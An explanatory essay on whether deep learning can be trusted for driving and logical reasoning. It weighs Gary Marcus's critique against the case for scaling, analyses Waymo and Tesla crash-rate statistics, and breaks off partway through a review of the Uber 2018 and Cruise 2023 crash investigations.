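# Can deep learning be relied on in safety-critical tasks and for logical reasoning?

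## The dispute and its terms

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples rather than written rules. To build a program that can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, developers show many labelled pictures to a neural network, a large mathematical function with many layers of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets the numbers. Deep learning became the dominant method in image and speech recognition after 2012. It now underlies driverless cars, programs that read medical scans, and language models, which are networks that are trained to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out instructions.

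People have long disagreed about whether to rely on deep learning systems where a mistake can kill, or where every step of an argument has to follow from the one before. The best-known critic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who holds that neural networks fail on cases unlike their training examples and that making them larger will not fix this. Other researchers and companies expect these failures to shrink with scaling, which means enlarging the network, its data or the computation spent on it. Many of them also argue that the systems should be compared with people, who make mistakes too.

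### How a network learns

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a long critique of the method, explains training with the example of handwritten digits. Each image enters the network as numbers that represent its pixels and passes through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of its connections, and passes on a result. The last layer has a unit for each digit, and the most active one gives the answer. At first the connection strengths are arbitrary, and so are the answers. For every labelled example, back-propagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and gradient descent shifts each connection a little in the direction that reduces it. After enough rounds, the network maps images to digits in a way that nobody wrote down. The network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers, which its developers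 set using roughly a million images.

The training distribution is the range of cases the training examples came from and how often each kind occurred. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones a system encounters in use. An edge case is a rare situation that the training data cover thinly or not at all. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus quotes an example from Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University: a driving system trained without pictures of overturned double trailers may fail to recognize one lying across the road, although any person would see that something big is in the way.

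A small experiment Marcus ran in 1997 illustrates the problem. He trained three-layer networks to copy a number, so that 12 in gave 12 out. The numbers were in binary (7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1), and all the training examples were even. The networks correctly copied those and some even numbers that were not in the training set, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. The unit for 1, the last binary digit, is off in every even number, so training only taught the network to leave that output off. No example taught it to link the output to the input.

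Suppose someone uses such a network on numbers of which one in a thousand is odd, and it gets every even number right and every odd number wrong. Its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. An average weights each kind of case by how common it is, so total failure on a rare kind hardly lowers it. Reliability here means how often a system does what people require of it under stated conditions, including rare ones.

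The network's behaviour is partly defensible, because the examples fitted two rules equally well: "copy the number" and "copy everything but the last digit, then write 0". People choose the first without hesitation, and much of the dispute is about whether networks can learn to do the same.

### Safety-critical tasks and logical reasoning

A task is safety-critical if a system's error in it can kill or seriously injure someone. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argues that errors are tolerable when a phone searches for photos, but not in radiology or driving. His phone immediately found an old photograph of a rabbit, and he didn't mind that it sometimes confused baby pictures of his two children.

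Logical reasoning means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Whether an argument is valid depends on its form, not its subject matter. The argument "all birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" is valid even though its first premise and its conclusion are false, because anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion. The argument "all dogs are animals; all cats are animals; therefore all dogs are cats" also has a false conclusion, but it is invalid, because its premises are true and do not support the conclusion. Someone who judged by plausibility would reject both arguments and be right only about the second. Replacing "cats" with "mammals" makes the second argument's conclusion true, but the argument is still invalid. A system trained on ordinary text, where valid form and plausible conclusions usually go together, could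 easily have learned to judge arguments by plausibility instead of form.

### The critics' argument

Marcus starts from the claim that a network does well on new cases that resemble its training examples and poorly on those that do not. In a filmed conversation, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he pictures the examples as a cloud of points. The network does well inside the cloud, where it can interpolate between points, and starts to fail outside it. The 2018 critique includes a larger example than the copying networks. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built a system that played the brick-breaking video game Breakout so well that it was credited in a popular video with realising that it should tunnel through the wall. A more efficient successor failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the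 middle of the screen. Those systems are old and far smaller than current ones, but Marcus maintains that the pattern is the same today.

Marcus wrote in 2018 that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any technique other than deep learning. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that an open world never runs out of unfamiliar cases. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* argues that nobody can list all the odd things that happen on a road, and that something new will turn up however much data a developer collects. A driver who meets a parade can reason that there are a lot of people about and that it is best to wait. A system that relies on stored examples may have none that match the crowd. Marcus expects the same problem in medicine and with household robots. The claim is hard to deny as stated, but it leaves open how quickly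 unfamiliar cases become rarer as data grow, and whether a system that meets one can do something safe, such as stopping.

Another objection is that some tasks cannot tolerate even rare errors. "When a single error can cost a life, it's just not good enough," Marcus wrote of deep learning in Nautilus. Taken literally, this argument is too strong, because human drivers and radiologists also make fatal errors and nobody concludes that they should stop work. The 2018 critique makes a more defensible argument, drawn from the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou. It argues that aircraft designers build complex systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, while machine learning has no comparable guarantees, so nobody can tell beforehand how often a network will err, or on what.

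Valid logical inference needs rules that apply regardless of content, and Marcus thinks symbol manipulation provides them. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program substitutes 12 for y and returns 14, and it would do the same for a number it had never handled. English speakers similarly add "-ed" to verbs nobody has used before, as in the psychologist Steven Pinker's example "outgorbacheved". Marcus applies the same idea to driving. He argues that a car should not need earlier examples of a trailer lying at a particular angle to avoid hitting it, because the general rule "don't run into big things" covers that case.

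The trailer is an awkward example for Marcus, though, because the car can't apply the rule until it has detected a large object in the camera images, and it may fail at that step. Marcus himself says in the Nautilus essay that purely symbolic systems have done a poor job of recognising images.

Finally, he denies that more data will supply the rules. Language models are extremely good at approximating how people use words, he told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, but approximating a function is different from learning it. He often uses multiplication as an example. No training set can hold every pair of large numbers, so a language model that works by resemblance will get some of them wrong, while a calculator runs one short procedure on any pair. The copying experiment supports him only in part. Adding units and layers did not help those networks, nor did earlier training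 on odd numbers in a different context. But the networks were tiny and had one narrow task, so the experiment cannot show whether a vastly larger network would learn general procedures from a very broad range of tasks.

### The case for scaling

Proponents of scaling tend to argue from which methods have succeeded in the past. The classic statement of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which looks back over 70 years of AI research. Rich Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of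 phonemes and the vocal tract, and computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helped at first in each case but then held the field back, until general methods that could use more computation brought a breakthrough. He expects this pattern to continue because the cost of computation keeps falling.

Sutton and Marcus both think the world is endlessly complicated. Marcus concludes that examples will never cover it, while Sutton concludes that handwritten knowledge never will. The expert systems of the 1980s, which held a specialist's knowledge as rules and failed when something unforeseen came up, support Sutton. The two also claim the same successes. Sutton counts search, along with learning, as one of the two general methods that scale. Marcus counts the tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as symbolic AI and calls the program a hybrid.

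More recent statements are blunter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2020 that it would "be able to do everything". Marcus quotes the remark with disapproval in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, restated the scaling hypothesis in February 2026. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the amount of training. Developers can also apply computation when a model is used. They train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps of its work, before it answers.

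Proponents of scaling can point to ARC-AGI-3, a test made of computer games that are new to the models. Infobae reports that the best score rose from 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026 to 81.2 per cent in November, with the same minimal software around the models both times. This rise is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the similarity claim, but it does not quite refute it. Developers had eight months in which they could train models on similar games, which would widen the range of training examples without showing that a network can handle cases outside that range. A user may not care whether the models went beyond their training examples or were trained on a wider range of them, provided that the examples cover the cases that matter.

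Sutton's essay is about which methods become most capable, not whether they become dependable enough for a given job. On dependability, defenders of driverless cars argue that machines, unlike people, don't drive drunk or high. This argument doesn't require a network to handle everything. Zipper (2026) repeats the point in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* but answers the title's question with "We Don't Know". The comparison with people also applies to logic, since people accept bad arguments when they like the conclusion.

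### Networks with rules around them

Many engineers hold a view between these two, that a learned system is acceptable as long as rules or checkers surround it. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, gives the example of an assistant that handles refunds. A language model instructed not to give refunds above 500 dollars will usually comply, but if the program that makes the payment enforces the limit, compliance no longer depends on the model. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained a model to answer in an exact format. The model scored 93 per cent on the company's test, and a programmed constraint on its output raised the score to 100 per cent. This approach works where someone can state the condition precisely enough for a program to check, which is easy for a spending cap but not for "do not hit a pedestrian".

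For 25 years Marcus has called for such neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit rules, search or a logic program, and he regards their spread as a vindication. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he cited a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points from the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which had leaked in the spring of 2026. He concluded that the product was better because of its symbolic part, not because of scaling. The leak shows that the conventional code exists, but measuring what it contributes would require varying the code and the model separately. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come closer to such a test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 63.9 to 99.1 per cent with software adapted to its own memory features, so the software around a model matters a great deal. But the rise from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent happened with that software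 held fixed.

Marcus's position has also become harder to test. If every loop and conditional around a network counts as symbolic AI, almost any working product is evidence for his view. However, he does not think current hybrids are good enough. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026) calls the approach a starting point and "not a panacea", and says that Claude Code still cannot be trusted. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes the more modest claim that hybrids are the most promising route for applications that need trustworthiness. In a 7 November 2026 interview reported by Infobae, Marcus accused the companies of hiding how far they had moved away from pure scaling, dismissed their additions as patches and said that the field had to start from scratch.

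Waymo, which runs robotaxis, says that more data and smarter models offer no shortcut to driverless cars, according to AInauten's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, a summary of an Axios interview. Waymo has an interest in this view because it has a head start of more than 15 years to protect.

### Three meanings of "rely on"

Some of the disagreement is about what it takes to rely on a system. Reliance can mean that the system does better on average than the people it would replace. Showing this requires failure rates for both the machine and people doing the same work in the same conditions. This comparison ignores whether errors are concentrated in particular cases. The copying network, at 99.9 per cent accuracy, beats a clerk who mistypes one number in a hundred, but its errors are all on odd numbers, while the clerk's are scattered. Similarly, cars that run the same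 network share its weaknesses.

"Relied on" can also mean that someone has shown the system's failure rate to be below a set limit, regardless of how often people fail. Koopman asks for something of this kind in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, where he argues that Waymo should keep away from school buses that are picking up or dropping off children until it can prove to school districts that it has completely solved its problem with them. A good overall record would not be enough for him. Meeting such a standard by testing alone takes many trials. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. A tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in a million trials.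 Those trials also have to resemble later use, and under distribution shift they may not.

The strictest meaning of "relied on" is that someone has proved the system correct. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or network meets a stated property for every allowed input, including rare ones. Chip designers routinely use it for microprocessors. But a proof covers only the stated property, and nobody has defined exactly, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian is. Logical reasoning is easier to verify because the rules of valid inference are exact. Once an argument is in a formal language, a simple program can check it line by line, whether a careful person or an unreliable network wrote it.

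## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes the largest record of cars driving with no human driver in the vehicle. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95 per cent. There were 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury, and also 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

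Waymo counted its own crashes but had to estimate those of human drivers, so the percentages can be no more accurate than that estimate, which researchers call the benchmark.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Robotaxi operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any physical contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. People rarely call the police about such minor collisions, so comparing all robotaxi reports with police records would make robotaxis look far worse than they are. Waymo instead compares crashes with injuries or inflated airbags, because both kinds of record identify them.

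The human figures come from state police records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo limits these figures to passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its own cars have driven few miles so far. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the human rate has to match Waymo's own rate, which counts Waymo vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, counting crashes gives one per 200 miles, while counting vehicles gives one per 100 miles. The difference is large in practice. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

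Some injury crashes are never reported to police. NHTSA estimates that share at 32 per cent, so Waymo in effect divides the human crash rate from police reports by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. This gives human drivers a rate of 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't correct the human benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so those two are probably a little too low, which makes Waymo look slightly worse by comparison.

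The last step is to weight the benchmark by area. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs of a city and 8 in its centre, and do 90 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.6. A robotaxi that splits its miles equally between the two areas should be compared with 5, the average people would have with the same split, rather than 2.6. Waymo divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each by the miles its cars drive there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

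### Independent figures, and why they differ

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) analysed 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest difference was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower than the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Waymo chose the method, though peer review gives some assurance about it.

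Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the preprint *Rise of the machines*, did a separate analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They took all operators' reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. They then read the operators' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, answering yes or maybe for 22 per cent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower (ratio 0.32, interval 0.25 to 0.40).

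Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction than Waymo did (68 versus 82 per cent), mostly because they included crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, they found a reduction of 81 per cent.

The rates behind those two injury figures are very different, though. Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's own figures are about two and a half times as high for both. Teoh and colleagues left out many of the most minor injury claims against Waymo, such as those where a person complained of pain and then left the scene, and did not adjust the human rate for unreported crashes. These choices lower both rates by about the same factor, so they have little effect on the ratio.

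The choice of comparison area matters most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's overall crash rate only 35 per cent below that of people. They compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although its cars drove mainly in the city. Their human injury rate is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47, and most of the rest presumably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo's weighting better matches where its cars drive, but it needs more modelling. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate 3 per cent higher than people's, based on two crashes.

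### Objections to the comparison

Many robotaxis that crash are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS analysis, 31 involved a car with no one in it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, measured the effect across several operators' driverless cars. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, against 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. A rough adjustment of the IIHS numbers on this basis would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 81 per cent to about 70 per cent.

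Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain the whole result, but the published rate still includes miles driven without passengers. If, for illustration, half of Waymo's miles were empty, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be twice the published rate, or about 64 per cent below the human benchmark.

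Another complaint is that the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars with few safety features. Waymo replies that these people are on the road and that robotaxi rides replace some of their driving. Teoh and colleagues accept this as one legitimate comparison but add that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a system "safe". Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because there are no good figures for the miles they drive. Waymo's study with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered 25 million miles, is a partial substitute. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent lower than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Old cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study can't separate careful drivers from careless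 ones.

The independent work also relies on descriptions that the operators wrote. Nearly all had passages blacked out, and a few were blacked out completely. Jang had a language model classify the same kind of reports and found that it tended to follow the operator's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. People may be less prone to this error, and Teoh and colleagues required two of their three authors to agree on each case. Even if they missed a quarter of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true number would be about 85 instead of 64, and Waymo's rate would still be 58 per cent lower.

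Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi stops suddenly and makes two other drivers collide. Police records leave out human drivers in the same situation, so the omission is fair unless robotaxis cause more of these crashes than people do, which can't be determined from the published rates. Crashes in which another car runs into a stopped Waymo do count. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes to June 2026, against 169 expected, a much smaller improvement than at intersections (15 against 404). The robotaxi is usually the one hit. Among rear-end crashes above his severity threshold, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

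None of these objections comes close to reversing the result for injuries. Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if Waymo's benchmark were more than five times too high, or if the IIHS estimate of human crashes were more than three times too high.

### What three serious crashes can show

The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes. A 94.8 per cent reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies about 58 expected and 3 observed. Serious crashes are roughly independent rare events, so their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the long-run average for this many miles is λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!.

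The upper end of a 95 per cent interval is the λ at which 3 or fewer crashes would have a chance of only 2.5 per cent:

e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 8.77.

The lower end is the λ at which 3 or more would have a chance of 2.5 per cent:

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 0.62.

Dividing both by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1 and 15 per cent of the human one, a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. The upper end of this interval is fourteen times the lower, but even the upper end is far below the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The interval does not allow for errors in the benchmark or in the count of three. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. Three more serious cases would double the rate, but the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

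The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance (e^(−1.9)) of having none.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any of these vehicles up to December 2024. Waymo's category "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, so its figures to June 2026 imply that at most about three of its crashes were fatal, apart from any still marked "unknown".

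The last section's calculation for repeated trials also works for miles. After n miles without an event, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n events per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Waymo's 50 million miles without a death show only that its rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would bring 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's record to the end of 2024 was therefore hardly any evidence about deaths.

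Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about 6 deaths. The chance of 3 or fewer would be 15 per cent, and of 1 or none about 2 per cent. Whether Waymo has already shown a lower death rate than human drivers could therefore depend on whether the true count is one or three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked through this problem in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4, which gives 214 to 273 million miles. Waymo has now driven about that far, but the calculation only works if nobody has died. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The relative error after k deaths is about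 1.96/√k, so measuring the rate to within 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before putting them on sale.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had made a more general argument in 1993, about software for aircraft and other critical systems. Designers wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how well a clean record predicts future reliability. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t without failing should give it a chance of t/(t + s) of running for a further time s. By this formula, driverless cars that have gone fifty million miles without a death have an even chance of going another fifty million without one, and a much smaller chance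 of going another billion.

When there are too few deaths to compare, researchers can study more common crashes instead. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained that comparing rates of minor collisions takes fewer miles, and that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest of four severity classes. Serious injuries are a closer proxy for deaths than minor damage is, and a large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely. But deaths may not fall by the same proportion, since fatal crashes involve higher speeds and other circumstances. Waymo has also simulated fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This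 is useful evidence, but the simulations include only crashes that people caused, so they cannot reveal a new kind of crash that only the software would cause.

### Software updates and new roads

All these formulas assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but Waymo adds up miles from many versions of its software. It defends this as normal practice in car safety research and points out that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version.

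Waymo's cars seem to have improved over time. Its explanation of its statistics gives an earlier count of 34 crashes with an inflated airbag in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The total is now about 80, so about 46 happened in the 200 million miles since, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark hardly changed between the two counts. If Waymo defined these crashes the same way both times, the newer cars have about half as many per mile, and the pooled figure understates how good they are. But an update can also introduce a fault into every car at once, and the average over past versions is a poor guide to that risk. Cars with this same good overall record recently had trouble with school buses, construction zones and flooded roads.

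Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to cities Waymo has yet to enter, or to other companies. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the published comparison leaves out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes already varies from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

There is some evidence that other companies do worse than Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driving in San Francisco, where Waymo had about a million driverless miles and its competitor Cruise 750,000. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

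### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, and its record is much harder to interpret. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or about one per 55,000 miles. The figures were first compiled by the news site Electrek. Jacobs compares this rate with one crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes, and concludes that Tesla's cars crash far more often.

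The human figures appear to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. The average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so one crash per 200,000 miles means about 9 crashed vehicles per million miles. Tesla's rate is 18 per million miles, but it is based on only nine crashes, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 8 to 34. The gap is therefore about twofold rather than tenfold, and chance alone could nearly account for it.

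This is only weak evidence in Tesla's favor, because every one of those cars had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. Monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would probably have had more. Waymo's figures come from cars without a monitor. Tesla also blacks out most of the description in its reports, so nobody outside the company can separate trivial bumps from crashes that a person would have reported, as the IIHS researchers did with Waymo's reports.

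The Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla built as a robotaxi, began carrying the public in Austin in September 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes by mid-November. Four of them involved cars with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. Several happened at walking pace, including one with an SUV at 0.4 mph, but one was at 53 mph, and its report gives the injuries as "unknown". Without the number of miles driven, the eight crashes don't show whether the Cybercab's record is good or bad. Loynds adds that every takeover by a remote operator in these reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would not include takeovers that prevented a crash.

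Tesla could settle much of this by publishing its mileage and the full reports. IIHS points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo voluntarily releases its driverless miles and other companies do not, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash.

### What the Waymo record is evidence about

Waymo's cars rely on more than neural networks. Each car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It compares the sensor data with detailed maps that Waymo made in advance. Neural networks identify the objects around the car, predict where they will go and propose a path. Other software, partly written by hand, checks the path before the car follows it. When the software can't interpret a situation, it can request information from a remote employee. Waymo also chooses which streets its cars use and when to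 keep them off the road.

The crash rates measure the networks and the safeguards around them together. They show that networks can do essential work in a safety-critical task when a company adds other safeguards, and they are evidence against the claim that deep learning has no place in driving. They don't measure how the networks would do alone. Lidar, for example, helps with Marcus's overturned trailer because the laser pulses bounce off a large solid object even if no network has learned to classify it as a trailer. The software still has to decide that the reflections come from something solid and not from spray or steam, but that is easier than recognising a trailer from an unfamiliar angle.

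A driverless car that stops safely and asks remote staff for help counts as a success in crash statistics. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid injuries, but it is much weaker evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar situations, because a person may have supplied the answer. This is hard to study because NHTSA's reports don't distinguish a remote employee who answers a question from one who steers the car.

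Tesla's design is closer to end-to-end learning, in which a network turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration with few hand-written steps between. Its cars have no lidar, so if the network misses an object in the images, there is no laser measurement to correct the mistake. If such cars drove hundreds of millions of miles without a monitor and had a low crash rate, that would be much more direct evidence about deep learning than Waymo's record. Even then, a difference in crash rates between the two fleets could come from their sensors, maps, streets or remote staff as easily as from how each company trains its networks.

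## What investigations of driverless-car failures found

Crash rates don't explain why a particular car failed, so people outside the companies depend on official investigations and on the recall reports that manufacturers file with NHTSA. A car may fail because its trained network misjudged the scene, engineers wrote a bad rule, nobody planned for the situation, or a person whose job was to help made a mistake. Only a network's misjudgment is direct evidence against deep learning, although companies often add the rules and the human helpers because they know their networks can make mistakes.

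### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified Herzberg from the moment the radar detected her, about 350 feet away.

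| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
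| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary.

The Uber car had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision. Uber let the software brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking at 5 m/s³, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds. From 20 m/s (about 45 mph), a car travels about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stops, for a total of 42 metres (138 feet). Marcus's rule "don't run into big things" would have been useful because the sensors had detected the object and only its classification was uncertain.

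When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule prevented it from braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried about false alarms, and they expected the operator to handle real emergencies. By the end of that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and in that case the system was designed to sound an alert and slow gently, not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

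The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The unstable classification very likely came from a trained network, but engineers had chosen to discard an object's tracking history when its class changed and to delay braking. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Afterwards Uber mostly changed the rules around the classifier. It made the software keep the tracking history and brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable, and it left Volvo's emergency braking on.

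### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and another from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline.

The empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light while a woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. A trained network predicted that she would leave the robotaxi's lane before the car reached her, and the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in that lane. She did leave the lane in time, but she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a rule to that effect written into the car's software would have given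 it more time to respond.

Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. Braking at that moment would have avoided contact, but the software did not command the car to brake until half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

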